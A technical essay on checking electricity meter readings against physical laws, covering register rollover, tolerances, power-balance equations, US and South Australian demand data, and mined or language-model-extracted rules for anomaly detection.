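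Many meters also keep running totals of energy, often with one register for energy imported from the grid and another for energy exported to it. Both registers count only upwards. If feeder C imports 100 kWh while a cloud passes and then exports 350 kWh in sunshine, all within 15 minutes, its net import is −250 kWh, or an average of −1.0 MW. A program that reads only the import register would calculate 0.4 MW.

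Software calculates power by subtracting the previous energy total from the latest one and dividing by the time between them. The result can be wrong if the register returns to zero between readings. A six-digit register that counts kilowatt-hours does this after 999,999, which at a steady 2 MW happens every 500 hours, or about every three weeks. If the register goes from 999,800 to 300 in a quarter of an hour, simple subtraction gives −999,500 kWh, or −3,998 MW. Adding 1,000,000 kWh to the difference gives 500 kWh and the correct load of 2.0 MW.

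That correction fails when a technician replaces the meter. Suppose the old register stopped at 640,000 and the new one reads 12 at the next collection. Adding 1,000,000 to the difference gives 360,012 kWh, or about 1,440 MW. Without a record of the replacement, the program has to discard that interval. In both cases the error is in the subtraction, so sending someone to inspect the meter would waste time.

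### Laws, definitions, equipment limits and habits

Some rules hold in every possible grid condition, while others only describe how people usually run the grid. A check may block a reading outright only if the reading breaks a rule that always holds.

| Kind of rule | Example at the substation | When a correct reading would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Losses in the wires are never negative | Never, if the description of the grid is complete and the readings describe the same moment |
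| Definition | Real power never exceeds apparent power | Never, if both values cover the same wires and the same period |
| Equipment limit | The transformer carries no more than 10 MW | During an overload, or after an upgrade that nobody recorded |
| Habit | Feeder C has never used less than 1.2 MW | On an unusual holiday, during a power cut, or after customers install solar panels |

The main law is that energy in equals energy out plus any change in stored energy. Another is that electrical resistance turns power into heat, never the reverse. The heat is proportional to the square of the current, so it is positive whichever way the current flows. If the three feeder meters add up to more than the substation meter while the battery is idle, the losses appear to be negative, so at least one reading must be wrong.

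Definitions are equally strict because they follow from how engineers calculate the quantities. Real power is the average of voltage multiplied by current. Apparent power multiplies the effective (root-mean-square) values of the two, ignoring whether they rise and fall together. An average of products cannot exceed the product of the effective values. With 105 amperes in each wire at 11,000 volts, feeder C's apparent power is:

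√3 × 11,000 × 105 ≈ 2.0 million volt-amperes

Real power cannot exceed apparent power, which is calculated from voltage and current. If a meter with the wrong transformer ratio reported 4.0 MW, twice the true value, the reading would break this rule if a separate device measured the current. If the same meter measured the current, that reading would also be doubled, to 210 amperes, and both readings would pass. A reversed meter would pass either way, because the rule limits the size of the real power, not its sign.

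Readings above an equipment rating can be correct. A rating is the load that equipment can carry without undue wear, and operators sometimes exceed it deliberately in an emergency. During the battery's mistaken charging, a hard check at 10 MW would have rejected the substation reading of 11.2 MW, which was correct and was the only sign of the overload.

A limit far above the rating is much safer. A 15-minute average of 2,000 MW on feeder C would require about 105,000 amperes, and the protection equipment would have disconnected the feeder almost at once. Some devices, such as solar inverters, also cap their own output electronically, so a reading of 4 MW from a 3 MW inverter is nearly always an error. But this check relies on the rating in the utility's register, which may be out of date if the owner has recently fitted a larger inverter.

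Habits are patterns in past readings and may not continue. They are useful for flagging a reading or lowering confidence in it, but using them as hard checks would reject correct readings, such as the 2.8 MW measured during the heatwave.

Only laws and definitions are safe as unconditional hard checks, and even these can be misapplied if the engine's record of the grid is wrong. For example, a check that rejects negative load readings on feeder C depends on both the law that gross load is never negative and a database entry listing the feeder as having no generation. The rule should include that entry as a condition, so that it stops applying when the entry changes.

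### Noise around zero

Suppose an operator disconnects feeder C for maintenance, so its true load is zero. The meter still has a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 0.01 MW, so about half of its readings are negative. If the meter reports every 15 minutes, a rule that rejected every negative reading would raise about 48 false alarms a day.

The remedy is a tolerance, which lets a reading fall slightly below zero before it counts as a violation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, the false alarms fall very quickly as the tolerance grows:

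| Lowest accepted reading | Chance that an idle meter reads lower | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 50% | 30 minutes |
| −0.03 MW | 0.135% | 8 days |
| −0.04 MW | 0.0032% | 11 months |
| −0.05 MW | 0.00003% | about a century |

The century estimate is optimistic, because real meters produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. False alarms also increase with the number of meters, so a utility with 1,000 idle feeders and a limit of −0.04 MW would still get about three a day. Loosening the limit to −0.05 MW would still catch a reversed meter on feeder C, because its reading would be far below that limit whenever customers are using a normal amount of power. The tolerance has to include a fixed amount, because a percentage of the reading would be zero at a reading of zero, where the tolerance is needed.

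Programmers often avoid the alarms by clipping, which means replacing every negative value with zero. This removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones, so the average is too high. For an idle load with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the remaining positive readings average about 0.8σ. They make up half of the total, so the overall bias is:

σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

On feeder C this is only 4 kW. But if a program adds up 1,000 idle feeders, clipping adds 4 MW of false demand. Without clipping, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.3 MW. The bias shrinks toward zero as the load rises, and is below 0.01σ at a true load of 2σ, because few readings there are negative.

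Clipping does more harm when the negative value is a real fault. It turns the reversed meter's −2.0 MW into zero, which looks like an idle feeder. The battery controller then calculates a demand of 7.0 MW, so it still charges and overloads the transformer, but the minus sign that would have revealed the fault is gone.

### Four years of American demand data

Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, tested the hourly demand figures that the EIA collects from balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the US grid. They screened 54 authorities from July 2015 to July 2019, almost 1.9 million hours in all. Their program applied eight rules in order, and each value counts under the first rule that flagged it:

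| Rule | What it flags | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or zero | Any value of zero or below | 863 | 0.05% |
| Identical run | The third and later hours in a series of equal values | 3,861 | 0.20% |
| Global demand | Values at least 10 times the authority's median | 170 | 0.01% |
| Global demand ± 1 hour | The hours next to those extreme values | 285 | 0.01% |
| Local demand | Values far from the level of the surrounding 48 hours and the usual daily cycle | 671 | 0.03% |
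| Double-sided delta | Spikes lasting a single hour | 1,212 | 0.06% |
| Single-sided delta | Sudden departures that last several hours | 181 | 0.01% |
| Anomalous region | Remaining values in the middle of a chaotic stretch | 1,773 | 0.09% |

Another 41,015 hours, or 2.16%, had no value. Together with the 9,016 flagged values, 2.64% of the hours needed replacing. Fewer than a tenth of the flagged values were negative or zero. All the other rules rely on typical patterns, such as demand changing smoothly from hour to hour, so a program that checked only whether each value was positive would have accepted more than 8,000 of the values that looked wrong.

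These figures count suspicious values. Ruggles and colleagues had no independent record of which ones were wrong, and some were probably correct. The authorities report in whole megawatts, so a small one can easily have the same demand for three hours running. When Ruggles and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates and ran the screening again, it flagged 720 hours, of which 608 were in runs of identical values, mainly at small authorities. In 11 other hours, the rule for local demand had rejected values that almost exactly matched the estimates, because rapid changes in the weather had moved demand away from its recent level.

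The count of negative values also depends heavily on which authorities it includes. Ruggles and colleagues left out two whose data were too irregular to repair. One of them, Seminole Electric Cooperative, had negative or zero values in 13% of its hours, or roughly 4,500 hours over four years. That is about five times as many as the other 54 authorities had together, and evidently came from a single faulty reporting process.

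No meter measures an authority's total demand. The authority calculates it as net generation minus the net flow to its neighbours, where a positive flow means power going out. If someone enters the flow with the wrong sign, the sign check on demand detects the mistake only when imports exceed local generation. For example, an area that generates 5 GWh in an hour and imports 10 GWh has a demand of 5 − (−10) = 15 GWh. Entering the import as a positive number gives −5 GWh, which fails the check. But if an area generates 17 GWh and exports 5 GWh, reversing the sign changes its calculated demand from 12 to 22 GWh, which passes.

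The EIA's own rule is more cautious. The agency treats a value as anomalous if it is missing, negative, zero, or at least 1.5 times the authority's previous maximum, and it replaces such values only when it calculates regional and national totals. Caution with high values makes sense because rare peaks determine how many power stations a region needs. But leaving errors in can also be expensive. *Usable electricity usage data for the United States*, by a member of the same research group, describes a region with four extreme hourly values. A planning model that kept them would build 60,000 MW of capacity instead of about 40,000 MW.

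The raw data still contain such errors. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, the EIA publishes the authorities' figures as it receives them, outliers included. Catalyst Cooperative, which prepares public energy data for researchers, has rewritten the screening rules in its own software and publishes the corrected values beside the originals. Its *Timeseries Imputation* reports an average error of 2 to 3% in the replacement values for balancing authorities, measured by hiding good values and estimating them. The original group's cleaned series, *EIA_Cleaned_Hourly_Electricity_Demand_Data*, now runs to December 2024. A later dataset that used the same method, *Estimated hourly electricity demand profiles for each county*, adjusted 1.5% of the raw values and again had to leave out the same two authorities.

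### Negative demand in South Australia

The EIA's instructions require demand to be positive at all times. But Catalyst Cooperative notes that the generation figures typically leave out rooftop solar, so the calculated demand is a net load. Rooftop panels were probably too few to explain the negative values from 2015 to 2019. With enough panels, however, a correct demand figure for a whole region could be negative.

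Operational demand has already fallen below zero in South Australia. This figure, published by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), is roughly the power that customers need from the wholesale market after using their own solar power. AEMO's *Renewables supply more than half of quarterly energy supply* (2026) reports a record low of −263 MW for the state in the last quarter of 2025. When operational demand is negative, the surplus from rooftops flows to neighbouring states or into large batteries.

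Negative values are common enough there to matter. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025), drawing on research by Modo Energy, counts 112 hours of negative operational demand between the start of 2025 and that November, or about 1.4% of the time. That is some 30 times the share of negative and zero values in the screened American data. A rule that rejected negative demand would have discarded the readings from all 112 hours.

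Clipping negative values to zero would also have hidden a warning. AEMO issues alerts when low demand may make the grid hard to keep stable. WattClarity's *New lowest points for ‘Market Demand’ in both VIC and SA* (2025) reproduces the notice for Christmas Day 2025, when the three alert levels for South Australia were 34, −117 and −468 MW. AEMO forecast a minimum of −237 MW, which triggered the second level. A program that replaced the forecast with zero would have triggered only the first. WattClarity recorded a low of −311 MW that day for "Market Demand", a slightly different measure.

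A rule that rejects any reading below the lowest demand ever recorded would have rejected correct readings in South Australia and needed constant revision. RenewEconomy's *Rooftop solar pushes South Australia grid demand to new record low* reported a record of 475 MW, set only a week after the previous one. Its *Solar eliminates nearly all grid demand as its powers South Australia* later reported a record of 100 MW.

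More solar power does not always bring lower grid demand, though. pv magazine's *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (2026) reports that grid demand fell to 2 MW on 31 August 2026, a record low for winter. techAU's *Australia’s rooftop solar boom just smashed two massive grid records* (2026) reports that in early October rooftop output reached a record 2,070 MW and covered 96.3% of the state's demand. That left about 80 MW for other sources. Home batteries charging at midday may be part of the reason. The Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026) found that they had raised daytime operational demand across Australia's main eastern and southern grid.

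A physical limit for the state can be calculated as for feeder C, by subtracting the most that customers' panels and batteries can supply from the lowest gross load. At noon this limit is far below −263 MW, so the check would accept the record and reject only very large errors. After sunset the limit rises, because only batteries and any other local generators can push net load below zero. An evening load of 2,000 MW recorded with the wrong sign would then be physically impossible if those sources could not deliver 2,000 MW.

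## How a constraint engine encodes and tests physical rules

The lowest reading that feeder C can give depends on what its customers have installed and on the time of day, so a constraint engine can check little from the number −2.0 alone. It also needs the reading's source and how the grid was connected at that moment. For each new set of readings, the engine attaches this information, aligns the readings to a common time, selects the rules that apply to the present switch positions, evaluates those rules and reports the results.

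### Describing each reading

A usable record for feeder C looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value and unit | −2.0 MW |
| Positive direction | From the busbar to the customers |
| Location | Feeder C, at the busbar end |
| Time | Average from 11:45 to 12:00 UTC |
| Quality flag | Good |

The engine converts all values to the same units and sign convention at this stage, so the rules don't need special cases for values in kilowatts or for batteries that report charging as negative.

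Comparing a reading with stored records can reveal some faults before any physical rule is applied. Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules*, a manual for software that utilities use to validate meter data, lists checks that compare a reading's unit and multiplier with those on file. The multiplier on file for feeder C is 4,000. If a technician has doubled the transformer ratio by mistake, the multiplier arrives as 8,000 and the reading fails the check, unless the technician has also copied the wrong ratio into the file.

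The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies that manage billing data to also confirm the meter's identity, which catches unreported replacements. An earlier CPUC list, in force from January 1998, already included this check and several of the other checks described below.

### Bringing the readings to a common time

Readings belong in the same equation only if they describe the same moment or the same interval. If they don't, the equation misses by roughly:

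timing error = rate of change × difference in time

Suppose the load on feeder B is rising by 0.1 MW a minute and its reading is three minutes older than the others. The balance is then off by 0.3 MW, even though every meter is accurate.

Clock errors affect averages over an interval less. CPUC allows a meter clock to be off by up to three minutes. With 15-minute intervals, a meter at that limit takes 12 minutes of data from the right interval and three from the next. If the load averages 2.0 MW in one interval and 3.0 MW in the next, the error is 3/15 of the difference, or 0.2 MW. If a clock has drifted further, the company must correct both the clock and the data recorded since it was last known to be right.

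Many programs put all the data on a regular time grid and fill the gaps by interpolation. *The Energy Navigator* (Plesser, Fisch and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitoring platform for buildings that does this before it evaluates any rules. Interpolation suits a report written the next day, but a live controller does not yet have the later reading that interpolation needs. Interpolation is also risky for fault-finding, because an interpolated value is a guess, and checking it against a rule does not test the meter.

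A live engine can instead keep the last reading and widen the tolerance as it ages. If feeder B's load never changes faster than 0.1 MW a minute, a three-minute-old reading needs an extra 0.3 MW of tolerance. After half an hour it needs an extra 3 MW, which is as much as the whole feeder uses, so the check is worthless. The engine therefore has to treat a reading as missing once it reaches a certain age.

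### Selecting the rules that apply

Substations often have a coupler, a switch that connects the busbar to a neighbouring one. Suppose an operator closes it and 3.0 MW flows in from the neighbour. The substation meter drops to about 6.2 MW while the feeders still use 9.0 MW, and the balance needs another term:

substation + coupler = A + B + C + losses + battery charging

An engine that kept the old equation would report a 3 MW violation even with every meter working. Each rule therefore has a condition, such as "coupler open", and the engine skips any rule whose condition does not hold. Oracle calls these conditions eligibility criteria. The rules that Plesser and colleagues describe can also depend on a timetable, so that a school has different rules on weekdays and weekends. For industrial plants, *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, ties the rules to the state of the control program,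 because that state determines how the controller interprets its sensor data.

The switch position is also a reading and can be wrong. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid* (Hudani, Haseeb and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a test grid where the code 10 means that a breaker is open, 01 that it is closed and 11 that it has a fault. If the coupler reports a fault, the engine can't determine which balance equation applies, but it can test both. If the readings fit neither, at least one reading is wrong, whatever the switch position.

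### Six forms of rule

Most physical rules take one of six forms:

| Form | Formula | Example at the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | lower limit ≤ x ≤ upper limit | C is at most 7.6 MW, because the protection disconnects the feeder above 400 amperes |
| Sign | x ≥ −tolerance | C is at least −0.05 MW while the feeder has no generation or storage |
| Equality | −tolerance ≤ left side − right side ≤ tolerance | The balance holds to within 0.4 MW |
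| Rate of change | change ≤ fastest possible rate × time | The battery's stored energy changes by at most about 0.5 MWh in 15 minutes |
| Running total | new total ≥ old total | The import register on feeder C never falls |
| Implication | if P, then Q | If the breaker on feeder C is open, its current is zero |

The balance tolerance of 0.4 MW assumes that each of the four meters is accurate to 0.1 MW and that the losses and the idle battery add no error. With the meter on feeder C reversed, the left side of the equation comes to 9.2 MW and the right side to 5.2 MW, so the rule fails with a difference of 4.0 MW. An offset of 0.3 MW on the same meter would pass.

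A rate-of-change rule is physical only where something limits the rate. Feeder C has no such limit, because its load can drop from 2.0 MW to zero the moment a breaker opens. The battery can't fill faster than its 2 MW rating allows, and frequency can't change faster than the rotating machines speed up or slow down. A rate rule would have helped the Californian inverters, which calculated that frequency was falling by 180 Hz a second. Even if every turbine lost its steam on a grid with half the usual rotating mass, frequency would fall by only about 15 Hz a second.

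Where no physical limit exists, engineers use typical behaviour instead. The spike check from CPUC takes the highest and third-highest values of the day, and the highest value fails if:

(highest − third highest) ÷ third highest > 1.8

If the third-highest value on feeder C is 2.0 MW, anything above 5.6 MW fails. The check therefore catches the error if software misreads kilowatts as megawatts and records 2,000 MW for a single interval. But if the error lasts for three intervals, the third-highest value is also about 2,000 MW, so the ratio is close to zero and the check passes. A fixed upper bound would still catch the error.

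The rule for running totals must allow for registers that return to zero when full, but it must also limit how far a register can advance. Without that limit, a program that treats every fall as a return to zero can never find a violation, because a five-digit register that slips back by 5 appears to have advanced by 99,995. At 7.6 MW, feeder C can import at most 1,900 kWh in a quarter of an hour, so any larger advance means that the register slipped, somebody replaced the meter or the data are corrupt.

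An implication restricts the readings only when its "if" part is true. A closed breaker with no current is allowed, because the customers may be using no electricity. When the rule fails, either the current reading or the breaker position may be wrong. CPUC has an implication for reactive energy, which swings back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing any work. If a meter records no ordinary energy in an interval, it should record almost no reactive energy either. A running motor uses both, so reactive energy alone suggests a faulty or wrongly assigned channel. The test is useful but is not a physical law, since a capacitor takes reactive energy and hardly any ordinary energy, and CPUC lets an investigator accept the reading as genuine.

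### True, false and unknown

If the reading from feeder C is missing, the engine cannot test the rule that readings must not be negative. Counting the missing value as a pass would let a dead meter pass every check, while counting it as a violation would report an impossible load whenever a message was lost. The engine therefore needs a third result, "unknown". The platform described by Plesser and colleagues divides this into "missing" for absent data and "undefined" for a calculation that has no answer, such as division by zero.

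Programmers who leave out the third value usually get one of the other two by accident when data is missing. Many systems store a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and most programming languages treat any <, >, ≤ or ≥ comparison with NaN as false. Raising an alarm if C < 0 is equivalent to raising one unless C ≥ 0 when C is a real number, but if C is missing, the first rule raises no alarm and the second does.

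An unknown input does not always make the result unknown. The breaker rule shows this:

| Breaker on feeder C | Current | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 A | True |
| Open | 105 A | False |
| Open | Missing | Unknown |
| Closed | Missing | True |
| Position missing | 0 A | True |
| Position missing | 105 A | Unknown |

The rule holds if the breaker is closed or the current is zero, even if the other value is unknown. The same reasoning works for sums. If A and B alone exceed a limit on the total of the three feeders, and C cannot be negative, the total breaks the limit even when C is missing.

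The engine's report has to include the unknown results. Otherwise, it would show no violations on a day when every communication link has failed. The report should also list every broken rule, with the readings involved and the size of the discrepancy. CPUC requires companies to run all the checks even after one has failed, and to record which ones failed in each interval. Knowing which checks failed helps with diagnosis, because a reversed meter on feeder C breaks both the sign rule and the balance, while a doubled reading of 4.0 MW breaks only the balance.

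### Three ways to evaluate the rules

The simplest method is direct evaluation, which puts the readings into each formula and compares the two sides. Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity subject to linear equations and limits. With it, the engine can treat the true loads as unknowns within 0.1 MW of the readings and look for any combination that satisfies all the rules. A satisfiability solver searches for true and false values that make a set of logical statements hold, and common versions also handle arithmetic.

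| | Direct evaluation | Linear programming | Satisfiability solver with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Any formula whose values are all present | Linear equations and limits with unknown quantities, for fixed switch positions | The same, plus "and", "or", "if" and unknown switch positions |
| Speed for one substation | Microseconds per rule | Typically milliseconds | Often milliseconds, but with no guarantee |
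| Explanation of a failure | The name of each broken rule | A set of limits that cannot all hold | A set of statements that cannot all be true |

Direct evaluation is fast enough for almost any number of rules. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) checked 3,259 rules on a small water network well within the one second between readings. But direct evaluation cannot calculate a missing value or show whether two broken rules have a common cause.

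Linear programming has trouble with nonlinear equations. Losses grow with the square of the current, so the engine has to estimate them beforehand or approximate the curve with straight lines. A solver that also has to work out switch positions may face a very large search, since thirty switches with unknown positions allow 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but a hard case can still take far longer than a typical one, which is a problem when a controller needs an answer within seconds.

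In *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders*, Bischof, Kainz and Valerio (2026) compare reasoning tools for a Siemens microgrid with solar panels, batteries and car chargers. A description-logic reasoner, which works with categories and the relations between them, can detect that a driver has requested an option the charger does not have, but not that 90 kWh won't fit into a 60 kWh battery, because that takes arithmetic. An add-on for arithmetic rules can check this when all the numbers are present, and a constraint solver can also handle unknown ones. The researchers have not yet evaluated their proposal.

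At a substation, it makes sense to evaluate most rules directly in every cycle and call a solver only when a rule fails or a value is missing.

### Minimal contradictory sets

When the readings and rules contradict each other, the operator needs to see the conflict without the hundreds of statements that have nothing to do with it. A minimal contradictory set is a group of statements that cannot all be true, but that stops being contradictory if any one of them is removed. The rule C ≥ 0 and the reading C = −2.0 form such a set. (The meter's error of 0.1 MW makes no difference, since the true value would still be −1.9 MW or lower.)

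A solver can find the set by starting with all the statements and removing them one at a time. If the remaining statements still contradict each other, the removed statement is irrelevant and stays out; otherwise it goes back in. A thousand statements take a thousand runs, or a few seconds if each run takes a few milliseconds.

The reading in this set may be wrong, but so may the rule, which relies on a database entry listing feeder C as having no generation. In this case, a second minimal set contains the balance equation and the readings from the substation and feeders A, B and C. Only the feeder C reading belongs to both sets. Dropping it removes both contradictions, while dropping the sign rule would leave the balance equation violated. The simplest explanation is therefore that the reading is wrong.

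With that reading dropped, the balance gives an estimate of the load on feeder C:

C = substation − A − B − losses − battery charging

C = 9.2 − 4.0 − 3.0 − 0.2 − 0 = 2.0 MW

The other three meters are accurate to 0.1 MW each. In the worst case, their errors all shift the result in the same direction, so C lies between 1.7 and 2.3 MW. Solving a linear program for the lowest and highest values of C that the other readings allow gives the same range.

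If feeder C reads 0.67 MW, the reading conflicts only with the balance. The minimal set then contains all four meter readings, so it does not identify feeder C's reading as the wrong one.

### Why a physics term in training is not a check

Researchers often build physics into a neural network by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The result is usually a better network, but it offers no guarantee that the outputs obey the rule. Suppose a network learns to estimate the load on feeder C from records made while the meter was reversed. The records put the load at −2.0 MW, and the designer has added a penalty for negative estimates. For a negative estimate y, the loss is:

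loss = (y + 2)² + λ × y²

The first term pulls the estimate towards the recorded value and the second towards zero, while λ sets how much the physics counts. The lowest loss is at:

y = −2 ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, the network learns to estimate −1.0 MW. Raising λ to 9 gives −0.2 MW, and raising it to 99 gives −0.02 MW. No finite λ makes the estimate obey the rule, but the −0.02 MW estimate would pass a sign check with a tolerance of 0.05 MW.

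The penalty also applies only during training. Once the network is in use, nothing checks its outputs against the balance equation unless someone adds a separate step to do so. A designer can force an output to be non-negative, but this is clipping, and it hides a reversed meter in the same way.

Physical checks can also provide inputs to a learned detector. Bahi and Masrur calculate how far the agents' statements deviate from the power balance and other physical relations, then pass these residuals to a neural network that scores each statement. They use clean data to set a score threshold that gives a chosen false-alarm rate. A large violation will tend to raise the score, but whether the system rejects the statement depends on what the network learned.

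The same problem arises when a language model applies the rules itself. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) puts rules into a model's instructions and has it look for anomalies in grid data. The test used a statistical rule, that a value should lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and the paper leaves physical rules for later work. Even if a model applies such a rule correctly nearly every time, it is less reliable than a line of ordinary code, which always applies it correctly. In the design checklist from Rojas and colleagues, designers list each check the software is to run, including power balance and voltage limits.

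### Rules from engineers and from operating data

Traditionally, engineers write the rules from their knowledge of the plant. Plesser and colleagues let an expert write a rule once as a template and connect it to the sensors of each new building. This is still slow work. Hudani and colleagues add that old plants often have outdated drawings, and that the rule-writers may not be able to see all of them because of confidentiality.

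Feng and colleagues studied a water-network testbed called WADI, which has 67 sensors and 36 pumps, valves and other actuators. Operators helped to derive 22 rules from its design diagrams. Not all rules of this kind are physical. In one of the paper's examples, a valve must be open when the water level in its tank is low. The control program normally opens the valve, but no physical law requires it to be open, so an operator who closes it by hand breaks the rule even if every sensor is working.

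Rule mining searches past data for such rules automatically. Supermarkets used the method first, to find products that customers buy together. For a rule "if X, then Y", two numbers matter:

support = share of all time steps at which X and Y both hold

confidence = share of the time steps with X at which Y also holds

Feng and colleagues required each rule to have a confidence of 100% and enough support to exclude most coincidences. They mined 3,259 rules from 12 days of readings taken every second, and they report better detection than with the engineers' 22 rules. They chose the settings so that the rules would flag at most one second in 10,000 on two further days of normal operation, a limit that allows nearly nine false flags a day.

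Without a sensible minimum for support, the number of rules grows very large. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) mined seven days of data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, and accepted combinations that had occurred in only one of 410,400 rows. This produced 4,502,209 rules with 100% confidence. That confidence is weak evidence when a rule's conditions occurred only once, because no other row could have contradicted the rule. According to *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), an early attempt at a water plant mined only pairs of sensors and actuators, and it raised too many false alarms and missed too many attacks for practical use. Later work there mined larger sets with more promising results.

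The clearest example from electricity is the study by Hudani and colleagues, who used EPIC, a small but real research power grid with two 10 kVA generators, solar panels and a battery. Four runs in 2018, lasting 98 minutes in total, produced 2,867 rows of data. From these they mined more than 100,000 rules with 100% confidence, or about 35 per row. They checked the 20 or so rules printed in the paper by hand and planned to test others automatically. They did not try the rules on faulty readings or on fresh normal data, so the study has no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

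Some of the printed rules only restate a single measurement. For example, if the breaker's "closed" signal is false, its "open" signal is true. Such a rule may catch a garbled status code but nothing else. Under a riskier rule, if one phase of the first generator carries no current, two power readings in the microgrid, where the solar panels and battery are, must be zero. This rule held throughout a 20-minute run, and both parts were true in 764 of the 797 rows. But the microgrid can supply power while the generator is off, which is much of the reason for having a microgrid.

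The run gives almost no evidence of a connection between the generator and the microgrid, because the two microgrid readings were zero in about 97% of all rows, whatever the generator was doing. The microgrid was mostly idle that afternoon. The 97% comes from the rule's lift, which the table lists as 1.034. For a rule with 100% confidence, lift equals one divided by the share of rows in which the "then" part holds.

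Even 764 successes in a row would be weak evidence for a law. A common rule of thumb is that if something has happened n times without an exception, the true rate of exceptions is below about 3/n, which here is 0.4%. At one reading a second, that could still mean up to about 340 false alarms a day. The rule also assumes independent observations, and readings from consecutive seconds of one afternoon are not independent.

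### Rules that language models extract from documents

Mining sees only the data, whereas a plant's manuals describe what is connected to what. Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *INVARLLM*, gave the documentation of the two water testbeds, SWaT and WADI, to five language models and asked for physical relations between the sensors. The models had to cite the page or diagram behind each relation and check that the units matched. They were to leave the coefficients open, so that a typical relation looked like this:

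rate of change of tank level = c₁ × inflow − c₂ × outflow

Language models invent things, so the next step compared each relation with recorded data. A statistical test scored how strongly the two sides of each relation moved together, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept relations that scored above a threshold (0.376 for SWaT). This removed some real mistakes, such as a relation between a tank's level and its inflow alone, which scored 0.348. A relation that also included the outflow pumps scored 0.541 and passed.

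However, the test measures association, not physical necessity. A relation that makes a chemical analyser's reading proportional to a flow passed with a score of 0.602, though no conservation law requires it. A simple water balance, in which one flow equals the sum of three others, scored only 0.448, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected it while keeping the analyser relation.

Abshari and colleagues tested the surviving rules on days when researchers had deliberately attacked the plants:

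| Testbed | Candidate rules | Rules kept | Attacks detected | Alarms without any attack | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 80 | 38 | 29 of 36 | 0 | 4.1% |
| WADI | 74 | 12 | 13 of 15 | 0 | 5.6% |

The last two columns seem to conflict because an alarm counted as correct if any part of it overlapped an attack, and alarms often continued after the attack had ended. On SWaT, 57% of the flagged readings came from normal operation. An operator would probably tolerate an alarm that ends late, but a controller that discarded every flagged reading would lose many good ones. Both sets of results come from water plants, and the method has not yet been shown to work on an electricity grid, where conditions can change much faster than the water level in a tank.

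The method has a further weakness for a fault like the reversed meter. It fits the coefficients afresh in each stretch of 10 minutes or more and raises an alarm when the fit becomes unusually poor. This happens while the stretch contains data from both before and after a change. At the substation, the fitted relation might be:

substation = c₁ × A + c₂ × B + c₃ × C + constant

After an electrician reverses the meter on feeder C, the equation fits poorly until the old data have dropped out of the fit. Then c₃ settles at −1 instead of 1, the equation fits perfectly again and the alarm stops, although the meter is still reversed. A balance equation with fixed coefficients would keep failing until somebody repaired the meter. Abshari and colleagues let the coefficients adjust to avoid false alarms when a plant changes slowly, but on SWaT the alarms stopped partway through an attack that lasted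 more than nine hours.

*Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) applies physical principles earlier, while the rules are being developed. Its method has language models write rules for heating and ventilation systems, then evaluates and refines the rules over many rounds, with physical constraints built into the refinement. According to the paper, rules written without such constraints may be incomplete or cause false alarms.

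An extracted rule that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict, which soon rejects good readings. If a language model records feeder C's 7.6 MW limit as 76 MW, no reading will ever violate the rule, and the check will pass for years without catching anything. Bischof and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own proposed system, which catches a mistranslated constraint only if it conflicts with a physical limit. Someone has to test each new rule with a reading that should fail as well as one that should pass.

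### When the equipment changes

A correct rule can become wrong when the grid changes. If the utility adds a feeder D with a load of 1.5 MW and no one updates the balance equation, the equation is immediately off by 1.5 MW. Operators who see the same false alarm every 15 minutes are likely to switch the rule off, which also removes the check on the other three feeders.

Other changes can stop the engine from testing a rule. Suppose the sign rule applies only while feeder C has no generation, and a customer registers 5 kW of solar panels. The engine then stops testing the sign, and a reading of −2.0 MW from a reversed meter passes. It is better to test the reading against the lowest possible net load, calculated from the registered generation and storage, minus the tolerance. With a lowest gross load of zero and a tolerance of 0.05 MW, the new panels move the limit from −0.05 to −0.055 MW,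 so the reversed meter's reading still fails.

Keeping rules current is an unsolved problem, especially for mined rules. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection methods, lists systems that change over time as a subject for future research. Abshari and colleagues suggest deleting the rules that involve the altered equipment and extracting new ones for that part of the plant. This works only if the documents are up to date and the staff who run the engine hear about the change. Rules written by engineers have a more ordinary remedy, which is to record with each rule the equipment it depends on and the dates between which it is valid. A work order for a new feeder can then also bring up the equations that need another term.

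## Checking measurements against each other

A rule about one meter can reject only values that the meter could never correctly report. Feeder C's reading of 0.67 MW, from a meter with one current transformer reversed, passes every such rule. Comparing it with the other meters' readings can reveal that something is wrong, because all the power the feeders use must come through the transformer that supplies them.

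### Power balance at a busbar

Kirchhoff's current law states that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out at every moment, because electric charge can't build up there. All the conductors that meet at a busbar also share its voltage, so the power flowing in equals the power flowing out. At the three-feeder substation, the power that the readings fail to account for is:

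mismatch = substation − losses − battery charging − (A + B + C)

With correct readings the mismatch is zero, apart from small meter errors. With the meter on feeder C reversed, it is 4.0 MW.

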